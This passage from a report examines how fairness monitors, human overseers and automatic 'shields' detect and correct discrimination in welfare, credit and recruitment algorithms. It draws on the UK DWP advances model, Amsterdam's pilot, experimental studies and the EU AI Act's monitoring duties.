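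It did so in July 2025. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. It compares how often the model referred each group, and how often an employee then refused the advance, which DWP counts as a correct referral. A value of 1 means the same rate as the comparison group, and DWP calls a difference "notable" if the value is below 0.80 or above 1.25.

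| Group | Compared with | Referral | Correct referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

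The figure of 49 for the oldest group may be unreliable because that group made up only 0.1% of the data. The result for people aged 55 to 65 is more worrying because the model referred them almost three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, yet their referrals were much less likely to be correct. DWP accepted that the model was not working as well as expected for some age groups and said it would retrain the model. It also decided to keep using the model, citing "minimal concerns" about discrimination, the fact that a person makes the final decision, and a typical delay of one day for legitimate requests.

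A result passes DWP's rather forgiving test if both figures are above 1 or both are below 1. Couples pass because the model referred them slightly less often than single claimants, even though their referrals were only a quarter as likely to be correct. That suggests the model referred too many couples for the amount of fraud that employees found among them.

The result for nationality would also look worse by Amsterdam's measure. Non-UK nationals were referred 2.27 times as often per request as UK nationals, and their referrals were about as likely to be correct. They were therefore at least 2.27 times as likely to face a mistaken referral. An equal success rate among the people referred does not make up for that, although a one-day delay is a much smaller harm than an investigator's visit.

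Another weakness is that a referral counts as correct if an employee refuses the request, so the model would look more accurate for a group whose requests employees wrongly refused more often. DWP reduces this risk by not telling employees the risk rating or that the model made the referral, and by mixing in randomly chosen low-risk requests. These random checks could also show how often the model misses fraud in each group, but the published tables do not include those rates.

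DWP could measure only age among the nine characteristics that UK equality law protects. It asks claimants optional questions about the others, but uses the answers only if at least 70% of people respond, and too few of the claimants referred had responded. It has therefore published no results on ethnic origin or sex for a model that had been in use for more than three years.

Weekly analysis could detect a large change in referrals, since the model scores almost a million requests a year according to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*. It could not reliably detect a change in how often referrals are correct, because employees reject too few flagged requests. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, DWP's most senior official, Schofield (2025), said employees had rejected about 7,000 over three years, or roughly 45 a week across all age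 groups and nationalities.

Later scrutiny has added little data. The IMA, the UK's watchdog for EU citizens' rights, closed its inquiry without further action in August 2026. *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (IMA, 2026) explains that DWP had shown the watchdog, partly through classified information, that the model does not use nationality as a risk factor. There could still be a gap between nationalities, because other information can stand in for nationality, and DWP's own figures show a gap for non-UK nationals in general. The IMA also referred to the 2025 assessment rather than a newer one, which suggests that DWP had not yet published the analysis it promised to carry out after retraining.

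In October 2026, a member of parliament asked for referral and outcome rates by protected characteristic. The answer gave no rates, on the ground that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). A month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing another model to choose existing claims for review.

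### What was caught, how late and by whom

| Case | Unfairness found | When | By whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (replay) | Higher false positive rate for black defendants | Just over two years after the first screening | Researchers, after ProPublica had already found it |
| Veterans' surgery (replay) | Changing gaps in error rates between groups | In a later study of ten years of data | Researchers |
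| Amsterdam, before the pilot | More wrong flags for non-Dutch and non-Western applicants | Before the model affected anyone | The city |
| Amsterdam, live pilot | Possibly more wrong flags for women and Dutch applicants | Within about three months of the pilot's end | The city |
| UK advances model (live) | More referrals of some age groups and of non-UK nationals | At least two years after launch, on the published evidence | DWP, with publication after outside pressure |

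The table omits the Google Play result because it shows a difference in treatment but not that anyone was worse off. Every other finding is a gap between groups. None of these cases tested whether a monitor can find an individual like Alexa, the invented PhD applicant whose score depended on a single place in a university ranking.

In both welfare cases, staff found the gaps through separate analyses, and no published evidence shows that an automatic alarm alerted them. A monitor that updated after every decision would not necessarily have detected gaps much sooner. The COMPAS monitor had to wait two years for outcomes, and Amsterdam had only a few months of live applications to analyse. DWP already knew of differences by age and nationality in February 2024, 17 months before it announced that it would retrain the model.

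The cases are also a biased sample, because they come from organisations that looked for unfairness or whose records outsiders could obtain. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and the French social security agency CNAF had never audited its model for bias. None of the evidence comes from a bank's or an employer's own monitoring, so we still know little about how well these methods work on live credit and recruitment decisions.

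## Who acts on a warning

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions was slow to act on the gaps it found in its benefit advances model. A monitor would not have shortened that delay, because it only issues warnings and doesn't change decisions. Most researchers would have a human overseer act on the warnings, with the power to look into a case and overrule the system. Others would have a second program change decisions automatically to keep the gap between groups within a limit.

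### The case for a human overseer

A bank employee who oversees 10,000 decisions can't examine each one closely, but she can use warnings to choose which ones to investigate. If she finds good explanations for most of the flagged cases, she also has better grounds for relying on the system than someone who has never checked.

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, give three reasons why human oversight might make decisions fairer. A person can correct biased outputs, bear responsibility when a machine cannot, and consider circumstances that the system ignores. They also list the common objections that overseers may rely too heavily on the system, have too little time, or know too little to challenge it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) counts oversight as effective only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. Oversight by an employee who approves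 everything would not meet this standard, even if she had the power to refuse.

### How often a warning is right

Suppose 1% of the bank's decisions are unfair, and the monitor flags 80% of those and 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 decisions, this gives:

| | Unfair decisions | Fair decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |

Only 80 of the 575 warnings are right, or about one in seven. The monitor is fairly accurate, but there are so many more fair decisions that even a small error rate produces mostly false alarms. If p is the share of decisions that are unfair, s the share of those that the monitor flags, and f the share of fair decisions that it flags, the share of warnings that are right is

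p · s / (p · s + (1 − p) · f)

Reducing false alarms raises the share of warnings that are right more than catching more unfair decisions does. If the monitor caught all 100 unfair decisions, still only 17% of its warnings would be right. If it caught 80 but flagged only 1% of fair decisions, 45% would be right.

Even if only one warning in seven is correct, the warnings are useful, since a flagged decision is 14 times as likely to be unfair as an average one. But if each warning takes ten minutes to investigate, investigating them all takes the overseer 96 hours, including more than 80 on false alarms. After dismissing six warnings in a row, she may not look closely at the seventh. Hospital staff call this alarm fatigue. Nobody seems to have measured it for fairness monitors, but it weakens the argument that false alarms do little harm because a competent overseer will recognise them, since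 even a competent overseer has to be paying attention.

### Noticing unfairness and being willing to act on it

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse the overseer's task with signal detection theory, a framework from psychology. It separates *sensitivity*, which is how well someone can tell unfair decisions from fair ones, from *response bias*, which is how readily they report a decision as unfair. A common measure of sensitivity is

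d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose the overseer accepts 70% of the correct warnings and 20% of the wrong ones. Her d′ is then 0.52 + 0.84, or about 1.37. If her manager tells her to take warnings more seriously, she will accept more of both kinds, but her d′ will stay the same. The table applies this to the 575 warnings above.

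| Overseer's attitude | Correct warnings accepted | Wrong warnings accepted | Unfair decisions changed | Fair decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant to act | 50% | 9% | 40 | 43 |
| In between | 70% | 20% | 56 | 99 |
| Quick to act | 90% | 47% | 72 | 231 |

The overseer who is quick to act corrects the largest number of unfair decisions, but she also changes more than three fair decisions for every unfair one she corrects. Some of those changes would deny loans to people who deserved them. To help her correct more unfair decisions while changing fewer fair ones, the bank has to raise her sensitivity, perhaps with more time per case, better training or clearer explanations. Langer and colleagues group the relevant factors by whether they concern the task, the system or the person.

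These calculations assume that somebody knows which decisions are unfair. Langer and colleagues point out that measuring an overseer's performance first requires choosing a standard of fairness. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, ask whether an overseer at a company using an AI system must accept the provider's interpretation of fairness. Without an agreed right answer, it is hard to show that the overseer was wrong to follow the system. Laux and Ruschemeier think expert testimony is, for now, the only viable way to prove automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

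### What 1,411 professionals did with biased advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight corrects a discriminatory system. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes to imitate work. To imitate borrowing, they received a small sum, which then tripled, and chose how much of it to pay back.

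The researchers trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used sex, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score. They strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The "fair" models did not use sex or nationality.

In summer 2023, 1,411 HR and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third had no AI advice, a third had advice from a fair model, and a third from a generic model. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The researchers told those advised by the generic model that relying on it might lead to discrimination.

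- **Following the advice.** Even when a model graded one applicant well above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. They followed the fair and generic models equally often.
- **Sex.** Without AI, the professionals favoured women. With a fair model this preference disappeared, and with a generic model they favoured men.
- **Nationality.** The generic models led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair models did not reduce bias by nationality.
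- **Pay.** Most professionals would have earned significantly more by always following the model, whichever kind they had.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed "algorithm aversion", or reluctance to follow a machine, rather than automation bias. The professionals ignored most of the advice, but this did not protect applicants from discrimination. Suppose a model always favours the man when a man and a woman compete, and overseers choose the man 55% of the time. Women then succeed in only 45% of these pairs, a gap of 10 points. The model's influence can therefore be too weak to notice in any single decision but still produce a gap that a group monitor would flag.

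The professionals' own preferences also affected their choices, but no more with AI than without it. The experiment showed no sign that prejudiced users treated a fair model's grades as a baseline and discriminated more precisely, as some researchers had feared.

The results suggest that a general caution may not be enough, since the users of the generic models had received one. Nobody was warned about a particular applicant, so the results don't show whether that would work better. The setting was also artificial. The professionals were paid for picking good performers, not for being fair, and none would have to answer for a discriminatory decision.

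In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 of the professionals said they represented their employer's point of view and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. A monitor could provide some of that feedback by measuring the gap in both the system's recommendations and the final decisions. If the gap is 4 points in the recommendations and 10 in the decisions, the overseers are widening it.

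### When the monitor gives no warning

An overseer can rely too much on the monitor as well as on the scoring system. In the example above, 20 of the 9,425 unflagged decisions are unfair, about 0.2%. That rate covers only the kind of unfairness the monitor checks for, so an overseer who is reassured by it could miss other kinds.

Suppose another 100 decisions are unfair in a way the fairness contract doesn't cover. Without a monitor, the overseer reads everything quickly and notices 30% of all unfair decisions, or 60 out of 200. With the monitor, she reads only the flagged decisions, but more carefully, and corrects 56 of the kind the monitor checks for. The monitor also happens to flag 5 of the other kind, and she recognises about 4 of them. The total is still about 60, though the bank probably feels safer with the monitor.

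A bank could mix randomly chosen unflagged decisions in with the flagged ones its reviewer checks, without telling her which are which. This would reveal only a large blind spot in the monitor. If she checks 300 unflagged decisions and finds none unfair, up to 1% of all unflagged decisions could still be unfair, even if she never overlooks one.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to find out whether oversight works. An auditor can use a checklist, which might ask whether the overseer has had training and whether the system has a stop button. This is cheap, but ineffective oversight could pass. The auditor can instead run an experiment to measure how often overseers notice problems and correctly override the system. This requires expertise in research with human participants, and the results may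 not apply elsewhere. The paper suggests running an experiment when the checklist gives no clear answer.

A bank could run a simple test of its human overseer by planting applications with known unfair scores among the real ones. If she caught 35 out of 50, her hit rate would be 70%, with a margin of error of about 13 points. However, the test would measure only how well she catches the kinds of unfairness that someone thought to plant.

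### Shields that change decisions automatically

*Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) proposes a program, called a shield, that makes the final decision in place of an overseer. For each applicant, the shield receives their group, the system's recommendation and a numerical penalty for changing it. The penalty can be low for a borderline applicant and high for a clear case. The bank sets a limit on the gap between groups and a period, such as the next 100 decisions. The shield must ensure that the gap is within the limit at the end of the period, while keeping the expected total penalty as low as possible.

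It works this out backwards. At the end of the period, the remaining cost v is zero if the gap is within the limit and infinite if it is not. Before that,

v = average over possible next applicants of min(v if it keeps the recommendation, c + v if it changes it)

where c is the cost of changing that applicant's recommendation. The only history the shield needs is the number of applicants and acceptances in each group, so preparing it for 100 decisions took about a second.

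For example, suppose the limit is 25 points and two decisions remain. The bank has accepted 4 of 8 applicants from group A and 1 of 4 from group B. The next applicant is from group B, and the system recommends rejection. The table shows the final gap, in points, for each possible ending.

| | Last applicant is from A, accepted | From A, rejected | From B, accepted | From B, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
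| Shield keeps the rejection | 36 | 24 | 17 | 33 |
| Shield accepts instead | 16 | 4 | 0 | 17 |

If the shield keeps the rejection, it must reject the last applicant if they are from group A and accept them if they are from group B. If the recommendation is equally likely to be acceptance or rejection, the shield will have to change it half of the time. With a penalty of 1 for that change, the expected penalty is 0.5. If the shield accepts the current applicant instead, any last decision stays within the limit, so the only penalty is for changing the current decision. The shield will therefore accept a borderline applicant when that penalty is 0.3, but keep the rejection when it is 1.

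### Guarantees and test results

A shield for demographic parity keeps the gap within the limit in every run, not just on average. The limit applies to the bank's actual decisions, so there is no margin of error. The shield calculates the expected cost from estimates of how often each kind of applicant and recommendation occurs. If these estimates are wrong, it may change more decisions than necessary, but it will still meet the limit.

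Occasionally, the shield can meet a very tight fairness limit only by making absurd decisions. If every applicant so far is from group A and the last one is from group B, group B's acceptance rate will be either 0% or 100%, so the shield must already have accepted all of group A or rejected all of it.

Cano and colleagues tested shields on four standard data sets covering income, reoffending, credit and bank marketing, with limits from 5 to 20 points. Models without a shield ended the period outside the limit in 44% of cases for demographic parity and 65% for equal opportunity, while models with a shield never did.

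But a period of only 75 to 100 decisions makes the shield look better than it is, because many gaps that size are due to chance. If a fair system accepts applicants from two groups of 50 at the same underlying rate of 50%, the groups' actual acceptance rates will differ by more than 10 percentage points about 27% of the time. A shield with a 10-point limit would then change decisions even though the system was fair. A longer period would reduce this problem.

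With a 10-point limit, the shields reduced accuracy by less than 9% for demographic parity. Accuracy fell further for equal opportunity, by more than 50% on the German credit data. The equal opportunity shield also requires feedback after each decision on whether the applicant merited acceptance, which a bank can't find out for people it rejects.

Keeping the gap small in each period doesn't always keep it small overall. Suppose that in one quarter the bank accepts 10% of 10 applicants from group A and 10% of 90 from group B. In the next, it accepts 90% of 90 applicants from group A and 90% of 10 from group B. There is no gap in either quarter, but over both quarters the bank accepts 82% of group A and 18% of group B.

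Cano and colleagues therefore also built a dynamic shield, which recalculates at the start of each period using all earlier decisions. Over ten periods of 50 decisions, it always kept the overall gap within the limit. A simpler shield, which starts over each period, did so in 96% of runs for demographic parity. The dynamic shield's guarantee requires enough applicants from each group, and only about half of the equal opportunity runs had enough.

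*Energy Shields for Fairness* describes a gentler method that changes decisions at random, with a probability that rises as the gap grows. Suppose two companies should each get half of the advertisements on a website. With one of the formulas tested, if company A's share reached 60%, the shield would overturn 4% of further decisions that favoured A, rising to 16% if its share reached 70%. The table gives average results for 500 decisions about people. The older shields had a limit of 15 points, while the energy shield also had a long-run target of 7.5 points.

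| Shield | Decisions changed | Final gap |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 24.7 | 2.6 points |
| Starting afresh each period | 23.5 | 3.6 points |
| Dynamic | 5.9 | 7.2 points |

The energy shield achieves a smaller gap but is guaranteed to stay within the limit only with high probability. If the system's behaviour keeps changing in unknown ways, no useful shield can guarantee that the gap will settle at a chosen value. Random changes would also be hard to explain to loan applicants, since two identical people could get different decisions.

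### Correcting decisions by group under EU law

A shield changes the decisions made about some people because of their group. In the example with two decisions left, if the last applicant is from group A, the shield could deny them a loan that the system had recommended, just to keep the gap below 25 points. That applicant could complain of direct discrimination.

The bank might defend the shield as *positive action*, measures to redress a group's past disadvantages, from targeted advertising to quotas. EU directives allow member states to adopt such measures but generally don't require them to, and some national laws don't cover private companies. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024) reviews the Court of Justice's decisions on positive action, which mostly concern women's employment.

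| Case | Measure | Court's decision |
|---|---|---|
| *Kalanke* | Automatic priority for a woman over an equally qualified man | Unlawful |
| *Marschall* | Priority for equally qualified women, unless reasons specific to a male candidate tip the balance | Lawful |
| *Badeck* | A minimum percentage of women, based on their share of graduates and students, without automatic preference | Lawful |
| *Abrahamsson* | Hiring a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man | Unlawful |

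Weerts and colleagues conclude that a preference may only break ties, must allow exceptions for individual circumstances, and must be proportionate. They expect courts to strike down most automatic corrections. A shield seems particularly vulnerable because nobody considers the individual applicant and because it must be able to overturn clear cases as well as ties to keep its guarantee.

One suggested alternative that might be lawful is to treat candidates as equally qualified if their scores differ by no more than, for example, 0.05, and to prefer the underrepresented group among them. A bank could restrict a shield to such cases and have a person review every change. The shield would then no longer be guaranteed to close the gap, because there might be too few ties. Judges might also find it hard to decide whether scores of 0.90 and 0.92 mean equal qualifications.

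Weerts and colleagues mainly reply that many corrections aren't positive action, because the original decision was never neutral. Suppose an employer trained its model on past hiring decisions by recruiters who underrated women. The women's scores are then too low, and correcting them prevents discrimination without giving women an advantage. The dating app Breeze asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether it could adjust its algorithm to recommend dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as others. The Institute said that this would not be preferential treatment and that Breeze was obliged to take measures.

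This reply is convincing when an organisation has evidence that its data or model is biased, but less so for a shield, which reacts the same way to biased data, real income differences and chance. Weerts and colleagues acknowledge that equalising acceptance rates may overcorrect and doesn't identify which people the bias affected. They consider fixing the source of the problem more promising, for instance by choosing a better outcome to predict or collecting different data. A shield may also close a gap by levelling down, which the Court does not accept.

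### From reviewing a case to withdrawing the system

A bank has several options between ignoring a warning and correcting decisions automatically, starting with a review of the case. If the warning concerns one person and the overseer finds that the score was unfair, she should look for others with the same problem. A quirk in how the system treats one university, for example, probably affects every applicant from it. If the warning concerns a group, the bank should first check whether a data error or a mixture of departments explains the gap. If neither does, it can reassess people it has already turned away.

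The response can become stronger as the evidence grows. The betting monitor suits this because, if there is no gap, the sceptic's €1 has at most a 20% chance of ever reaching €5, 5% of reaching €20 and 1% of reaching €100. A bank could start a review at €5, prepare a new model at €20 and suspend the system at €100.

Suspending the system stops it from doing further harm, but people then have to make the decisions, and they may be no fairer. In Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment, the professionals favoured women when deciding without AI advice, and both Germans and Italians said they preferred applicants from their own country. The monitor should therefore keep running during a suspension so the bank can compare human decisions with the system's.

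Retraining addresses the cause and is less likely than a shield to raise legal problems, but it can make gaps worse, as updates did in one of the surgical risk models and as retraining may have done in Amsterdam. A bank can reduce this risk by running the new model alongside the old one for a while and comparing their decisions, while acting only on the old model's decisions.

Withdrawal makes sense when retraining fails or when the system predicts the wrong thing, as the hospital algorithm did by predicting costs instead of illness. The employee who reads the warnings will rarely have the authority to withdraw a system. The bank should therefore decide before the first warning who may suspend or withdraw the system and on what evidence. If a vendor supplied the model, the bank can stop using it but may be unable to retrain it, so its contract should require the vendor to help.

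## What the AI Act requires once a system is in use

A bank can write its own rules for suspending or retraining a model, but many organisations will do only what the law requires. The amended AI Act, which Osborne Clarke reproduces, requires providers to track how their systems perform in use, and deployers to monitor the systems they operate and report certain risks. It never mentions fairness monitors, but the provider of a credit or recruitment system could hardly track performance well without comparing groups from time to time. A yearly analysis might be enough for that, without a program that reads every decision.

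| Duty | Article | Who owes it | What a monitor could contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | Provider | Evidence of risks that appear only in use |
| Checking data for bias | 10 | Provider | A record of past decisions, if the provider retrains on them |
| Logs | 12, 19, 26 | Both | Running counts that outlast the logs |
| Information on performance for particular groups | 13 | Provider | Live figures to compare with the stated ones |
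| Human oversight | 14, 26 | Both | Warnings about decisions and gaps that an overseer would miss |
| Accuracy and feedback loops | 15 | Provider | Signs that errors are growing for one group |
| Monitoring the system in operation | 26 | Deployer | The monitoring itself, or part of it |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | 27 | Public bodies, some private firms, lenders | Evidence that the assessment is out of date |
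| Post-market monitoring | 72 | Provider | Comparable figures from many customers |
| Reporting serious incidents | 73 | Mainly the provider | The date, size and duration of a gap |
| Giving authorities documents | 21, 26, 77 | Both | Records that an equality body can check |

### What the provider decides before release

Article 9 requires a risk management process that runs for the system's whole life, with regular reviews, according to the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator. The process must take account of what the provider learns from post-market monitoring. Before release, the provider must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has set in advance. Article 17 requires the provider's quality management system to specify which tests to run before, during and after development, and how often.

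The Act leaves the provider to choose what to measure, what limits to set and how often to check. A provider could commit to an equal opportunity gap below 5 percentage points, or it could set thresholds for accuracy alone and argue that these suit the system's purpose. The second choice would be hard to defend for a recruitment tool, because Article 9 also covers risks to fundamental rights, but no article explicitly rules it out.

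The bias checks in Article 10 cover live decisions only if the provider later uses those decisions to retrain the model. A monitor's counts would help with the checks at that point, because they show how many people from each group the old model rejected, while the retraining data may include outcomes only for the people it accepted.

Articles 13 and 15 require the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy and, "when appropriate", its performance for specific groups. A single accuracy figure can hide a large difference. Suppose a recruitment tool judges 91% of applicants correctly in a group that makes up 95% of the total, but only 71% of everyone else. Its overall accuracy is

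0.95 × 91% + 0.05 × 71% = 90%

An employer that has only the 90% figure and later measures 71% for the smaller group can't tell whether the tool has deteriorated or was always this bad. The vendor's original figure for each group would give the employer's monitor a baseline.

Article 15 also requires accuracy to be consistent throughout the system's life, without specifying whether this applies to each group. This matters because updates designed to restore the overall accuracy of the surgical risk models for US veterans did not always narrow the gaps between women and men. The explicit rule on feedback loops covers only systems that keep learning in use. A lender that retrains its model by hand every year could create the same kind of loop more slowly, but only the general rules on data and risk would apply.

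### What the logs can leave out

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, in logs that help people identify risks, carry out post-market monitoring and follow the system's operation. The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. For credit scoring and recruitment, the Act does not expressly require a log to include the applicant's sex or ethnic origin, the final human decision, or whether a borrower repaid.

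A log with only a time, an application number and a score would be almost useless for fairness monitoring. A rejected applicant's lawyer could argue that such a log fails Article 12, because nobody could use it to identify a risk of discrimination. The argument seems good for final decisions, but adding ethnic origin to every log would create the privacy problems that Article 4a is meant to limit. It would be safer to keep group data in a separate file, under code numbers, and link it to the log only to update the counts.

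Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months of logs can contain too few decisions about a small group to measure the parity gap precisely. A bank with 1,000 applications a month would have 6,000 decisions, of which 300 would concern a group that makes up 5% of applicants. With a separate 95% interval for each group, the error in the parity gap would be about 10.5 percentage points.

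If a bank deletes its logs after six months, a monitor can still keep running counts, but the bank can't match a five-year loan to the score that led to it unless its lending records include both. The provider must keep its post-market monitoring plan for ten years as part of the technical documentation, so the plan could last much longer than the records of the decisions it was supposed to cover.

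### The argument that effective oversight requires a monitor

Biewer and colleagues think that using a monitor like theirs is a legal duty when nothing else would make human oversight effective. They based this on the draft Act. In outline, the argument is:

1. People must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use.
2. The oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to fundamental rights, which include discrimination.
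3. An overseer who reads one application and one score often can't tell whether a similar applicant would have received a very different score.
4. A monitor can search for such an applicant and show the overseer the result.
5. If no other measure would allow effective oversight, the law therefore requires the monitor.

The final text keeps most of this. Article 14 still requires effective oversight, mentions "appropriate human-machine interface tools", and includes risks to fundamental rights among those oversight should reduce. The provider must also supply the system in a form that lets overseers detect anomalies and unexpected performance.

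The Commission's 2021 draft required overseers to "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations. Under the final Act, they need only "properly understand" the relevant ones, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. But the Act also requires deployers, as the draft did not, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, which could reasonably include a monitor.

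The difficulty is with step 5, because there will often be another way to make oversight effective. A bank that scores loans with a simple formula of five variables can let its overseer read the formula. A vendor can search before release for pairs of made-up applicants that the system treats unfairly. An employer can have a second person review a random sample of decisions, or plant test applications to find out what its overseers miss. None of these measures is quite equivalent to checking every decision, but the Act requires only that oversight be effective.

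The argument is strongest for opaque systems that make many decisions, such as a language model that ranks thousands of CVs. But this monitor works least well on such systems, because the model may give the same CV different scores. Biewer and colleagues have also demonstrated it only on a toy hiring system. A court would probably hesitate to call the monitor legally necessary before anyone had shown that overseers do better with it.

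The same reasoning applies at least as well to monitoring groups. Even a well-trained overseer who handles one application at a time can't notice a 10-point gap in acceptance rates between groups unless somebody counts the decisions. Counting them also takes fewer resources and is better tested than searching for made-up counterparts. If Article 14 requires any kind of fairness monitoring, it is more likely to require regular group comparisons.

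The instructions for use can create a legal duty more directly. Article 14 lets the provider build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out, and Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions for use. If a vendor's instructions require a bank to run a fairness monitor, the bank generally has to run one, even if some other form of oversight might have been effective.

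### The case for a narrower reading

A sceptical lawyer could reply that the Act contains no fairness measure, no maximum gap between groups and no schedule for checking. It relies on words such as "appropriate", "proportionate" and "where relevant". Legislators specified minimum log contents for biometric identification, so they could have set similarly specific requirements for discrimination in lending. On this reading, a vendor that compares men and women once a year, records the result and corrects serious problems has done enough.

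The lawyer is probably right that the Act doesn't require anyone to update an estimate after every decision, but the conclusion that nobody has to compare groups at all is much less convincing. The rule on post-market monitoring (European Commission, *Article 72*) requires providers to collect and analyse data "actively and systematically" throughout the system's life, so a vendor can't just wait for complaints. The data must allow providers to judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, including those on data, oversight and accuracy.

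How often a provider checks a system for unfairness should depend mainly on how many decisions the system makes. If a tool ranks 100,000 applicants a month, a fault could affect more than a million people before a yearly check finds it. If an employer has 200 applicants a year, a daily update would add almost nothing, because the interval around the measured gap would stay too wide to be useful. A provider could justify how often it checks by calculating how long it would take to detect the smallest gap it considers serious, and how many people the system would affect in the meantime.

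### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system "on the basis of the instructions for use". A deployer that has reason to think the system may present a risk, even when used as instructed, must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for such systems. The risk must be to health, safety or fundamental rights and go beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the system's purpose.

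The Act gives deployers an incentive not to measure disparities. A bank that measures a 10-point gap may have to suspend its model, and it would have had less reason to suspect a problem if it hadn't measured. The duty to monitor is supposed to prevent deliberate ignorance, but what it requires depends largely on the vendor's instructions, so short, vague instructions can suit both vendor and deployer. Regulators could address this by asking whether a vendor's instructions would allow a careful deployer to notice discrimination.

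Deployers that control the input data must also ensure that these data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. If a city lender starts using its model in a rural region, a count of applicants by region and group would show how much these applicants differ from the people described in the instructions. The count doesn't require loan outcomes, so it could give a warning within weeks.

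If financial services law already regulates a bank's internal governance, complying with that law counts as meeting the AI Act's duty to monitor the system. Whether the bank must compare groups then depends mostly on financial rules and the instructions for use. The exception refers only to the "monitoring obligation", so the duties to suspend a risky system and report serious incidents probably still apply.

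A bank that develops its own scoring model is also a provider, so it has more duties than a bank that buys an equally risky one. Under Article 17, complying with financial governance rules satisfies the duty to have a quality management system, except for risk management, post-market monitoring and incident reporting. The bank may include post-market monitoring in its existing processes if they give an equivalent level of protection.

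Lenders, public bodies and private firms that provide public services must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. Most private employers don't have to. Under Article 27, the assessment must describe which groups the system is likely to affect, what harm they may suffer, how human oversight will work, and what the organisation will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

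A bank could use this assessment to record which gap it will measure, what size of gap leads to a review, and who can suspend the model. The bank must update the assessment if it considers that any of the elements have changed. A monitor can provide evidence of a change, for instance that applications from one group have doubled. The European Commission published a draft template for the assessment on 16 November 2026 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). The draft is open for comments until 15 January 2027, and the Commission invited deployers to test it on their own systems.

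### The provider has the model and the deployer has the people

The Act gives the provider the main duty to analyse performance, but the provider often lacks the data. For example, a recruitment vendor knows how its model works and can change it, but its customers know who applied, whom they interviewed and whom they hired. Article 72 mentions data that deployers "may" provide, and Article 26 requires deployers to inform the provider "where relevant". Neither article clearly gives a vendor the right to a monthly table of decisions by group.

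A single employer may also have too few applicants to detect anything. Suppose 40 employers use the same tool, and each has 270 applicants from group A and 30 from group B in a year. With separate 95% intervals, the error in the parity gap would be:

| Data | Applicants from group A | Applicants from group B | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One employer | 270 | 30 | 36.0 points |
| All 40 employers | 10,800 | 1,200 | 5.7 points |

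No single employer could detect a 10-point gap with these intervals, but the vendor could if all 40 sent their counts. The vendor should calculate the gap within each employer and then average the results. If it added all the counts together first, a difference in where people applied could look like a difference in how the tool treated them, as in the example of the two departments.

Pooling can also hide a local problem. If the tool treats group B fairly at 39 employers and badly at one, the average will barely change. The vendor should therefore also look for outliers, although with 30 applicants from group B it would detect only extreme cases. Grouping employers by industry or type of job would be a useful compromise.

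Counts are less sensitive than individual records, but very small ones can identify people. If an employer reports that it accepted neither of its two applicants from a group, the vendor knows what happened to both. For ethnic origin and other sensitive characteristics, Article 4a's ban on sharing data makes this a legal problem too. Employers could report less often, combine small categories, or use the encrypted counting method, which gives the vendor only the total for all customers.

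The Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components, but not between the provider and its customers. The sales contract therefore has to settle which counts customers will send, how often, and how quickly the provider must investigate a gap. An employer with few applicants has reason to want these terms, because its own monitor has too little data to detect a gap reliably.

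Customers who correct the vendor's system themselves risk becoming its legal provider, because Article 25 gives that status to any deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system. A monitor that only reads decisions shouldn't count as a substantial modification. A shield that overturns the tool's recommendations might, if the vendor did not foresee the shield in its original assessment and it affects the system's compliance with the Act. The customer would then take over the provider's duties, including post-market monitoring.

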